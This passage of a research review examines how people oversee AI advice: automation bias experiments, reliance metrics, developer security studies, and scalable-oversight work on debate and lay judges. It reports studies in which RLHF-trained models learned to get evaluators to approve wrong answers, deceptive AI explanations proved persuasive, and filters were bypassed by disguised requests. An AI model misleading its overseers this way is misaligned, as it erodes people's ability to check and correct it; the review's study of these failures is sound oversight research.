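In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT on each of seven puzzles. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. Those working alone solved 45.8%. Those with access solved 71.0% when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Setting the AI to be wrong therefore lowered their score by 14 points compared with working alone, and by almost 40 compared with setting it to be right. People with access were 77% confident on average, against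 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

The second experiment limited some participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, they solved 32.6% of the puzzles, compared with 46.9% for people who had unlimited time. Under the time limit, participants who used the AI at least twice solved 71.3% when it was right but only 12.1% when it was wrong. A rushed user with a good tool can therefore look highly competent until the tool gives a wrong answer.

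In the third experiment, some people received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without the rewards and feedback. This fits the cost-benefit model, in which people check more when errors cost them more. But the same people received both the rewards and the feedback, and the feedback alone could have taught them that the AI was often wrong.

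Pay and feedback together improved people's answers in every condition, but a faulty AI still led people to solve far fewer puzzles than they did alone. With pay and feedback, people solved 64.2% of puzzles alone and 45.5% when the faulty AI was available. Without them, people solved 42.4% alone and 30.7% when the faulty AI was available.

Accuracy figures can't show that people stopped thinking, which is what the word "surrender" implies. Someone who read the AI's explanation, checked it badly and found it convincing would give the same answer as someone who copied it at once. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice also became less willing to admit that they did not know, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. That matters for oversight because an overseer who says she is unsure gives her organisation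 a chance to ask someone else.

### Experts doing realistic work

Experiments that use puzzles or faces may make people look less careful than they are at work. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) examined why studies of AI that explains its recommendations disagree about automation bias. They counted nine studies that found it and four that found little or none. Of those that found it, five used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their work. Three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups add up to ten rather than nine, so the counts are approximate.) All four studies that found little or no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their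 work.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no reason to review the advice properly. The pattern of results is consistent with this explanation, but the studies differed in other ways. Most of those that found bias asked people to predict an uncertain future, which is harder than checking something in front of them. A fairer test would give experts and online workers the same task.

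Experts don't always do better than lay people in these experiments. DHInsights, a trade news site, describes experiments in which doctors considered a treatment moderately effective even though patients had recovered just as often without it. The doctors were apparently no better than lay people in an earlier study at noticing that the AI had misclassified the patients. The radiologists, physicians and teachers who accepted wrong advice also had knowledge that online workers lack and did tasks close to their usual work, but no real patient or student depended on their answers.

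Experts can also underuse good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence, although the same shadow on an image can cause errors in both.

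Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

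The share of advice that a person accepts is easy to calculate but a poor measure of reliance. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two doctors each accept 80% of its advice. One accepts all 80 correct suggestions and rejects the 20 wrong ones, so she is right every time. The other accepts 60 of the correct suggestions and all 20 wrong ones, so he is right in only 60 cases.

Acceptance also includes answers that people would have given anyway. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the AI followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. Many of them would probably have made the same mistakes without it, because the wrong answers were the tempting ones and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

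Researchers can separate influence from coincidence by asking for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four diagnostic settings, including MRI, X-ray and ECG readings. Among the measures they discuss are two ratios:

relative AI reliance = correct switches to the AI ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

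relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Suppose a doctor first disagrees with the AI in 30 of 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in 20 of them, and she switches to its answer in 15, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. She is right in the other 10 but keeps her answer in only 4, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. She now agrees with the AI in 91 cases, but she reached the same answer on her own in 70 of them, so the high agreement rate is not evidence of blind trust. The advice corrected 15 of her answers and made 6 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 9. The two ratios show that she would gain most from getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

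Counting her switches is also not enough. She switched in 21 of 30 disagreements (70%), but that figure combines wrong answers she corrected with right answers she spoiled.

Campagner and colleagues found that clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but the advice improved decisions by very different amounts. Their measure of self-anchoring compares the odds that a person wrongly keeps her own answer with the odds that she rightly switches to the AI's, so it would be 1 if both happened equally often. In the MRI study it was 6.94, so the clinicians' main problem there was ignoring the AI when it was right and they were wrong. A manager who saw only a high rate of agreement might have told them to trust the AI less, and made the problem worse.

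Asking participants for their own answer before they see the AI's advice can change how much they rely on it, which is what researchers want to measure. The request is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think first. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore underestimate reliance in an office where the AI's suggestion is on the screen from the start.

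### What the laboratory leaves out

Researchers usually make AI errors common to study them in a reasonable time. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. If the AI had been wrong in 1% of cases, each physician would have needed about 300 cases to encounter three errors, which would have taken more than 62 hours.

| Experiment | Suggestions available to each person | Wrong suggestions |
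|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 50 | 12 |
| Qazi and colleagues, diagnoses | 6 | 3 in the group given errors |
| Goulas and colleagues, marks | 1 | 1 |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | up to 7 | about half |
| Pearson and colleagues, faces | 80 | 40 |

An experiment with so many errors can greatly exaggerate the overall harm from a good tool. If wrong advice lowers a physician's score by 28 points but appears in only 1% of cases, the average loss is about 0.3 points, and better advice in other cases could easily outweigh that. Sánchez reviews a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Such a tool can help patients overall and still mislead radiologists in the cases it gets wrong.

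Laboratory experiments may, however, overstate how likely people are to catch any given error at work. Signal detection theory predicts that reviewers who do their best will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Participants who notice several mistakes in an hour have a good reason to become suspicious that a caseworker with a reliable tool lacks.

The experiments also lack long runs of correct output, for the same reason. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, whereas a user at work may see hundreds before an error. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review article, describes an experiment in which the order of correct and incorrect suggestions did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones. This counts against complacency building up quickly, but reordering a set of test cases does not closely reproduce months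 of reliable output.

Participants also know that no patient will receive the wrong drug because of their answer. Real stakes might make them more careful, but real work also brings queues and interruptions that might distract them. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients in which clinicians accepted incorrect computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

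*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, reports a more reassuring result. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. They regard this as compelling evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting its output. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly reached the same conclusions the doctors would have reached themselves. In that case, we could learn little from the notes about what the doctors would do when the chatbot was wrong.

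## Experiments on developers working to a deadline

A developer's first task is to make a program do what the client wants, and safety usually comes second. A registration page that lets people sign up looks finished even if a thief could read the stored passwords. The doctors and teachers who received AI advice had a wrong answer in front of them to reject, but developers often have to notice that something is missing.

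Much of the experimental evidence comes from computer security, and password storage is a good test because experts agree on what a developer should do. The program should put each password through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse, and store the result instead of the password. It should first add a salt, a random string that makes identical passwords produce different results. Repeating the calculation many times slows down a thief guessing passwords in bulk. Developers can use ready-made code to do all of this.

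### Students who built a registration page

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to finish the registration page of an imaginary social network. They told ten students to store passwords securely, and told the other ten only that the study was about how easy programming tools were to use. Half of each group used Spring, a set of tools with a built-in function for secure storage, and the other half used tools without one. The researchers scored each program from 0 to 7 and counted 6 or more as secure.

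None of the students without the request protected the passwords. Seven of the ten with the request hashed them, and four met the standard for secure storage. Three of those four used Spring's built-in function. The five students who had Spring but no request did not use that function, though it was available to them.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this, because those five students all showed a good understanding of hashing in interviews afterwards. One student who had the request couldn't explain hashing correctly but still scored 6 by using Spring's function, although the rest of his program didn't work.

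Eight of the ten students who weren't asked for secure storage said the task didn't require it, or that they hadn't known it did. Some hadn't thought about security until they saw the questionnaire at the end. Others said a real company would have a supervisor or security expert to deal with it. One said, "There is definitely another person that understood these kinds of things." The director and caseworker in the benefits agency make the same assumption about the developers.

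A second study brought the number of students to 40. Twelve of the 20 given the request protected the passwords to some degree, and again none of the other 20 did. Of the 28 students who submitted insecure programs, 15 said they would have done better for a real employer, though they may have said so out of embarrassment.

### Freelancers who thought the job was real

In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers to build the registration page for a photo-sharing site and told some of them to store the passwords securely. They excluded from their statistics one freelancer who had suspected the job was part of a study.

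The researchers counted a freelancer's program as secure if it used any hashing, even unsalted MD5, an old and fast method. The table also shows results under the stricter standard from the first student study, which required a score of at least 6.

| Participants | Asked for secure storage? | Used any hashing | Scored at least 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first study | Yes | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
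| Students, first study | No | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Freelancers, first submission | Yes | 13 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Freelancers, first submission | No | 4 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

Having a real client made less difference than the students had predicted. Most freelancers who were not asked to protect the passwords left them unprotected, and several said the client should have put security in the task description. Asking for security helped, but many of the freelancers who tried to protect the passwords did it poorly.

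Part of the gap between the two groups of freelancers could reflect who took the job. At €100, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted when the offer mentioned security, and 12 of 18 accepted when it didn't. Those who felt less able to store passwords securely may have turned the job down. However, the researchers also went back to 18 freelancers whose code stored passwords in plain text and asked them to store the passwords securely, which three of them had already been asked to do. Twelve then used hashing. Differences between the groups can't explain that improvement, because the same people changed their work after a short message.

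The freelancers' behaviour fits the cost-benefit model. Security took them extra time, while any loss from a stolen password would fall mainly on the site's users. One freelancer asked for another €20 to add security. For those who received the later message, the extra work took a median of just over three hours, compared with three days for the whole job. Doubling the pay to €200 had no clear effect on security, but with about ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect.

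Some freelancers tried to protect the passwords but chose a method that didn't work. Eight used Base64, which only rewrites text in a different set of characters, so anyone can reverse it. One of them thought the result would be very hard to decrypt. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), a study of developers' reasons for their storage methods, also found that developers who stored passwords insecurely believed they were following best practice. If a client asks only for "secure" storage, a developer may therefore deliver an insecure program while sincerely assuring the client that it is secure.

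The freelancers' accounts of their own habits were also unreliable. Of the 30 who said they would store passwords securely without being told to, 14 had sent an insecure first version.

### Developers employed by companies

Freelancers have to price each job and may never see the client again, while employed developers have colleagues and often a longer-term interest in the product. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) compares the students and freelancers with 36 company developers. The company developers submitted significantly more secure programs than the students, and chose better technical settings than either of the other groups.

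*On Conducting Security Developer Studies with CS Students* (2020) reports that an explicit request for security and tools with built-in support still made a significant difference to company developers, as they had to students. Studies of students are therefore a poor way to estimate how many professionals will get security right, but they are more reliable for finding out what helps.

The benefits agency could apply this by including the breakdown by age, nationality and disability in the developers' task. It would also have to specify the test, such as the share of sound claims that the tool wrongly flags in each group, because developers could misunderstand a request for a "fair" tool as easily as a request for secure passwords.

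### What time pressure changes

Deadlines can't explain most of the password results. The researchers set no time limit for the freelancers, and most of those who weren't asked for security still left it out. A longer schedule gives developers time to add a control, but they also need to know that someone wants it.

The student experiment provides weak evidence about deadlines, though it wasn't designed to test them. In a pilot with seven students, Naiakshina and colleagues advertised a session of about four to five hours, with a maximum of eight. Students who hadn't finished in the estimated time became frustrated and gave up, and the researchers received insecure programs that didn't work. For the main study they advertised eight hours, but they also clarified the instructions and raised the pay, so the extra time may not explain the improvement.

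Other researchers have deliberately varied time pressure. In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) reviewed 102 papers on the subject, including experiments on several kinds of software work.

| Task | Speed under pressure | Quality under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a program by hand | More faults found per hour | Fewer faults found |
| Reviewing requirements | More faults found per hour | Slightly fewer found, possibly by chance |
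| Writing test cases | Better scores for the time spent | No detectable difference |
| Writing database queries | No gain | Fewer correct, clearly so for simple queries |

Pressure usually made people faster, but it didn't in the database experiment. The researchers suggested that participants had no good way to speed up that kind of work. Designing an algorithm may also be hard to speed up. At one telecom company, time pressure was the root cause of 70% of faults in algorithms but only 17% of faults in which a function was missing or wrong.

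The experiment on requirements and test cases is the best evidence that some pressure can be harmless. It created pressure with a reward, whereas the experiments on manual testing and database queries restricted people's time. A reward may have left participants free to slow down when they needed to. But the experiment was small and could easily have missed a moderate loss of quality.

A manager can also mistake a gain in speed for better testing. Suppose a program has 20 faults. A tester with ten hours finds 12, or 1.2 an hour. With four hours she finds 8, or 2 an hour. That is two-thirds faster, but the program is released with 12 faults remaining instead of 8.

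The time a hurried tester saves could go towards another tester's work. In an experiment on manual testing with 130 students, the researchers calculated that several hurried testers could together find 71% more faults for the same total effort, or about the same number with 59% less effort. The calculation assumes that the testers work independently, so it would not hold if each tester relaxed because others were checking too. Someone also has to sort out the duplicate reports.

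Studies of company records have had mixed results. One study of distributed software projects measured time pressure by how many tasks ran at once, and found that the expected number of defects was 47.1% higher at the greatest pressure than at the least. Another found no increase in defects on projects with shortened schedules. A third, of 66 projects, found that some budget pressure improved speed and effort but too much made them worse. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a difficult project may both run late and contain more defects.

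Kuutila and colleagues conclude that small to moderate time pressure makes development more efficient, but that pressure generally lowers quality. They counted nine papers that found lower quality and three that found higher quality, though two of those three effects were close to zero.

These experiments may understate how a deadline affects a safeguard, because a participant whose whole task is testing can test badly but can't decide to skip it. At work, testing comes near the end of a project, so earlier delays leave less time for it. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle, more than named any other. Models built from interviews with developers describe people who work harder under pressure but start to skip code reviews and tests. *Human-centred cyber secure software engineering* (Renaud, 2022), a position paper, suggests that testing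 may look like a luxury under an unrealistic deadline, and adds that developers don't welcome the many errors it is likely to uncover.

In an experiment on choosing software to buy, participants under time pressure paid more attention to broad topics and less to details. Requiring a written explanation of the choice is a possible remedy, since participants searched for information best when they had to write one and were also short of time. The participants were students, but their task resembles that of an approver choosing between suppliers.

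### Developers who use AI assistants

AI assistants that write code can relieve some of this pressure, but they also make the developer a user who must judge an AI's output. *Insecure by design?*, a January 2026 briefing paper by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, reviews how developers use these tools and what can go wrong. It cites surveys in which well over 90% of professional developers used AI tools, although the surveys come from GitHub, which sells such a tool.

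Their main example resembles the registration page. They asked ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for code to let people upload files to a website. The code worked, but it would have let an attacker save files outside the intended folder, overwrite other files and upload harmful programs. A developer who tested it by uploading a holiday photo would have seen nothing wrong. One example can't show how often this happens, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

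Glas and colleagues argue that both beginners and experienced developers are at risk. Beginners may accept code because it runs, without knowing what else to look for. Experienced developers know more about security but can overestimate how well they review code. In an interview study published in 2024, developers were confident that they could catch flaws in AI-written code, but they were less able to identify risks than they thought.

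The review also cites two experimental papers from 2023. It cites Perry and colleagues for the finding that developers may assume the AI knows better than they do, and may regard its code as more secure than a person's. Such developers may never look for a flaw. But even a developer who carefully examines a short piece of code may be unable to see what it will do in a larger system, and the review cites Sandoval and colleagues for the point that some weaknesses become critical only there. Both papers tested tools that are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

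Some difficulties don't depend on a particular model's error rate. Assistants can produce code faster than people can review it. The same request can also produce different code each time, so a careful review of one version doesn't show that the next is sound. Glas and colleagues add that many organisations haven't decided who is responsible for checking AI-written code, which again lets each person assume someone else will do it.

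An assistant might also fix the problem the password experiments exposed. A developer who asks for a registration page without mentioning security gives the assistant the same incomplete task that the researchers gave the students. The developer's oversight does no harm if the assistant hashes and salts the passwords anyway, but otherwise he has to notice the omission in code he didn't write.

Repeating the registration task with a current assistant would test this. Researchers could randomly assign developers to work with or without the assistant, and with or without an explicit request for security. If the assistant supplied good security by default, the request would make much less difference among developers who used it. A fair test would also include a less familiar security measure than password storage, since an assistant's training data will include many examples of hashing.

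### From ordinary software to AI safeguards

The password and time-pressure experiments concerned ordinary software. None of them put a deadline on people building or testing a safeguard for an AI system, so applying the results to the benefits tool is an inference.

The inference is strongest for controls that the developers' task doesn't mention. Like the students, the developer of the benefits tool can deliver something that works in a demonstration but lacks such a control, such as a test of how the tool treats disabled claimants. The people who would suffer from the omission aren't at the demonstration to complain. The time-pressure results also suggest that a hurried tester will find fewer of the tool's faults, even if she finds more per hour.

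Asking developers for an AI safeguard may achieve less than asking them for secure password storage did. A developer can add good password storage in a few hours with ready-made code, and an expert can confirm it by reading the program. To break down results by disability, a team needs data it may not have and must decide which differences matter. However, people hired to test AI safety may need no reminder, because safety is their main task, though they can still run out of time.

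An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by giving developers a claims-screening tool with known faults, including one that affects only disabled claimants. The researchers would vary the deadline and whether the instructions asked for results by group. They would have to record both how many faults each developer found and whether the developer checked results by group, because a developer who skips a test needs a different remedy from one who runs it badly.

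## Experiments on judges who cannot verify what they are told

Approvers can rarely rerun a test themselves, and the director of operations at the benefits agency is no exception. Suppose the agency also wants a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, and the supplier claims that "the filter blocks 99% of harmful requests". The director can sign, refuse or ask questions, but she doesn't have the supplier's test requests or staff who could write new ones.

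### A filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests

The figure depends on which requests the supplier tried. Suppose it tried 900 plainly worded requests and 100 disguised ones, such as a request for a forged tenancy agreement presented as part of a novel. If the filter blocked all the plain requests and 90 of the disguised ones, it blocked 99% overall but only 90% of the kind a determined fraudster would send. By adding another 9,000 plain requests, the supplier could raise the overall figure to 99.9% without improving the filter.

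If the developers chose the test requests, or used them while building the filter, the test may show only that the filter blocks what they had already thought of.

A small test gives an imprecise figure. If a filter blocks 99 of 100 harmful test requests, its true block rate could plausibly be from about 95% to almost 100%. If it blocks 990 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 98.2% to 99.5%. These ranges assume that the test requests are a random sample of the harmful requests the chatbot will receive, which is rarely true. The 99% also describes a single attempt. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 wordings would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

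The figure doesn't measure how many harmless requests the filter blocks. A filter that blocked everything would block 100% of harmful requests. Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 requests a month, 100 of them harmful, and the filter wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. The filter then blocks 99 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones, perhaps including questions from people who have just fled a violent partner.

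| Question for the supplier | What the director can judge herself | What she needs an expert for |
|---|---|---|
| Which requests did you try? | Whether they resemble what claimants might send | Whether they cover the known ways around filters |
| Who chose them? | Whether the developers chose them or saw them in advance | Whether similar requests were in the training data |
| How many did you try? | Whether the number was 100 or 10,000 | Whether they differ enough to count as separate tests |
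| How many harmless requests did the filter block? | How many claimants that would affect each month | Whether the harmless requests included difficult ones |

The director needs no training to ask these questions, but she can check only part of each answer. An independent audit could check the rest. Without one, she is in a similar position to the lay judges in experiments on scalable oversight, which is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

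### Judges who expect the AI to be right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people judged an AI's answers on subjects they knew little about: law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

In the first study, 192 people gave their own answers to four questions and then questioned a chatbot running GPT-3.5. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Consulting the chatbot raised accuracy across all participants from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% if they had simply copied its answers.

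Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it did make people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, without a comparable loss of accuracy on the others. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. It still matters for approvers, because requiring their consent protects people only when a claim is false.

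The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the AI's own answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person drew out contradictions, pieced together information from several questions, or both. In another 20, the AI supported the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions will work less well on an AI that is consistently wrong, and may not work at all on a supplier with a well-rehearsed presentation.

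The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers judged 48 answers from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received an AI-written list of questions to look into, but it didn't help. Those with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, though that group was small and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random.

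After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Those who could earn $15 for each correct answer showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that fits their existing beliefs. A person who confirms one true statement in a wrong answer may become more confident in the whole answer.

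The director could make the same mistake when she checks the supplier's claim. She might confirm that the test took place, that the report gives the 99% figure and that another agency uses the same filter. All of that could be true even if the filter lets through one disguised request in ten. Recchia and colleagues add that an evaluator may lean towards approval before she reads anything, because she assumes that a system worth evaluating must be capable.

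### Output trained to win approval

Many AI developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and the developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first to earn high predicted ratings. This could create the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warned of, in which training rewards output that wins approval even when it is wrong.

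Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked 35 experienced readers to judge answers to questions about long stories within three minutes, and 10 students to judge solutions to programming problems within ten. Training the models on human feedback barely improved their accuracy, but it made people more likely to approve wrong outputs.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
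|---|---|---|
| Story questions, signal built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general signal | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges made an effort, and those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. But people tend to write simple tests, and the researchers had rewarded the model for passing them. Likewise, a supplier who knows which four questions the director always asks can prepare for them without improving the filter.

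Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined this experiment's code and concluded that much of the result may come from major bugs. The program cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The scoring model didn't see the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. In the programming task, the program cut off about a third of the problems.

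Chandna and colleagues repeated the story task with the general signal, a newer model and the full stories. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model trading accuracy for a better score. They didn't repeat the other two settings or the part with human judges. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but doubt that this experiment shows how much this happens in normal training.

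Wen and colleagues showed that the same people, under the same time limit, can find some wrong outputs much more convincing than others. An approver with a good record of rejecting clumsy false claims can therefore still accept a well-written one.

### Two advocates and a lay judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed supervising powerful AI through debate. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The hope is that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

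For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either one AI adviser or two that argued opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The advantage of debate was clear among people with mainstream views, but among sceptics it could have been due to chance.

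The single adviser was persuasive whichever side it took. People who started out wrong switched to the right answer in 75% of sessions when it argued for the truth, and people who started out right gave up the right answer in 51% of sessions when it argued for a falsehood. People could tell good arguments from bad ones only to some extent.

A single adviser also made some people more confident in their mistakes. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by about 20 points with one adviser and 10 with two. If a director feels surer after a supplier's presentation, her confidence is weak evidence that the claim is true.

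In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Their experiments involved 507 people. In the main debate condition, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

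The 16-point gain is weaker support for debate than it seems. The debate group started, by chance, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing a second time would have improved its score. Judging from the percentages, the group had about 92 people. That gives the final figure a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so 57.6% on its own is not clearly better than guessing.

Combining judgements produced larger gains. When the researchers grouped participants into small panels and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% among people who talked the question over after reading a debate. An organisation with several approvers may therefore do better by collecting their views separately before they meet.

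Debate was less reliable when the judge was an AI. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A busy director can't assume that a cheap AI system would judge the arguments as well as she could.

Recchia and colleagues point out that debate is usually compared with an adviser who is wrong half the time, which is easy to beat. A supplier's claims may be true much more often than that. They recommend comparing debate instead with an AI that argues for the answer it would normally give. In 2025 they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any method had beaten that standard. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem by having one model propose an answer and another criticise it, so neither has to defend an assigned falsehood. But its main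 aim was to produce better training signals for AI rather than to help people decide.

The value of hearing an opponent depends on how often the original claim is false and how much harm a mistake would do. If 95% of suppliers' claims are true, a critic will rarely change the agency's decision, and the agency may see the critic's fee as wasted.

### Evidence and small checks

The opponent also needs access to the evidence. In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues summarise, debate outperformed a single adviser when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters had no extra information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. An approver is usually in the same position as the judge who couldn't see the text, because the supplier has test results that she hasn't seen. A critic who has read only the supplier's summary can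 question the 99% figure but can't discover that the filter missed ten disguised requests.

Evidence from one side is not enough to keep a judge from being misled. In the COVID-19 experiment, the single adviser had reference sources and was supposed to cite them properly, yet it still talked people out of right answers half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A report whose quotations are all accurate can still leave out the passage that matters.

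People also have to look at the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI fact-checking, found that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice, while those who trusted it less were more likely to use the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making people distrustful would make them better judges.

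Another approach is to replace one large judgement with several small checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses this mathematically for a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. The protection depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Anyone using the method must supply estimates of both.

The director could do one such check herself by picking 20 requests at random from the supplier's test list and watching the filter handle them. If the filter blocks only 80% of the list, it has about a 1% chance of blocking all 20. If it blocks 95%, the chance is 36%, so she could easily miss the difference between 95% and 99%. She can catch a grossly false figure this way, but she can't tell whether the list itself was fair.

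Small checks help only if they are relevant to the claim. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, the AI-written list also broke a hard question into smaller ones, but it didn't improve accuracy. Experts thought only about 40% of the items were likely to help a non-expert. A long checklist of easy questions could make the director feel thorough without helping her find the filter's weak point.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

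People can be persuaded by a reason that contains no information. In 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz studied how people responded when someone asked to go ahead of them at a photocopier. For a small job, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, but for a larger job it worked no better than giving no reason.

Researchers now call an AI explanation of this kind "placebic". *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes the effect as a rise in perceived trust that comes from the presence of a justification, whatever its content. In the paper's own evaluation, participants welcomed the explanations and spent more time looking at them, but they did not accept significantly more of the AI's advice or become more confident in their decisions.

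Explanations with some content can do more harm than empty ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no experience of AI who read a written explanation switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). Among people who had used AI before, the figures were 36.9% when it was wrong and 51.1% when it was right.

Explanations can also strengthen belief in misinformation, according to *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier studies in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially when they knew little about the subject. An approver who asks a supplier to "explain the 99%" may get a clear account of how filters work that would be equally true of a bad filter.

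### Persuasion by volume

The amount of information can also persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, an AI or a human tried to change someone's view on a political issue in a text conversation. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

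The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It also made fewer factual claims under these limits, down from about 37 per conversation to 12.

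People were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

These were mostly political opinions, which usually have no right answer, and the AI had instructions to persuade. Volume alone might be less persuasive for a factual claim about a filter. Still, a supplier can now use AI to produce a 300-page file supporting its product, while the official who has to question it may have only an afternoon to do so. A page limit for both sides would be an easy precaution, though nobody in these experiments tested one on approvers.

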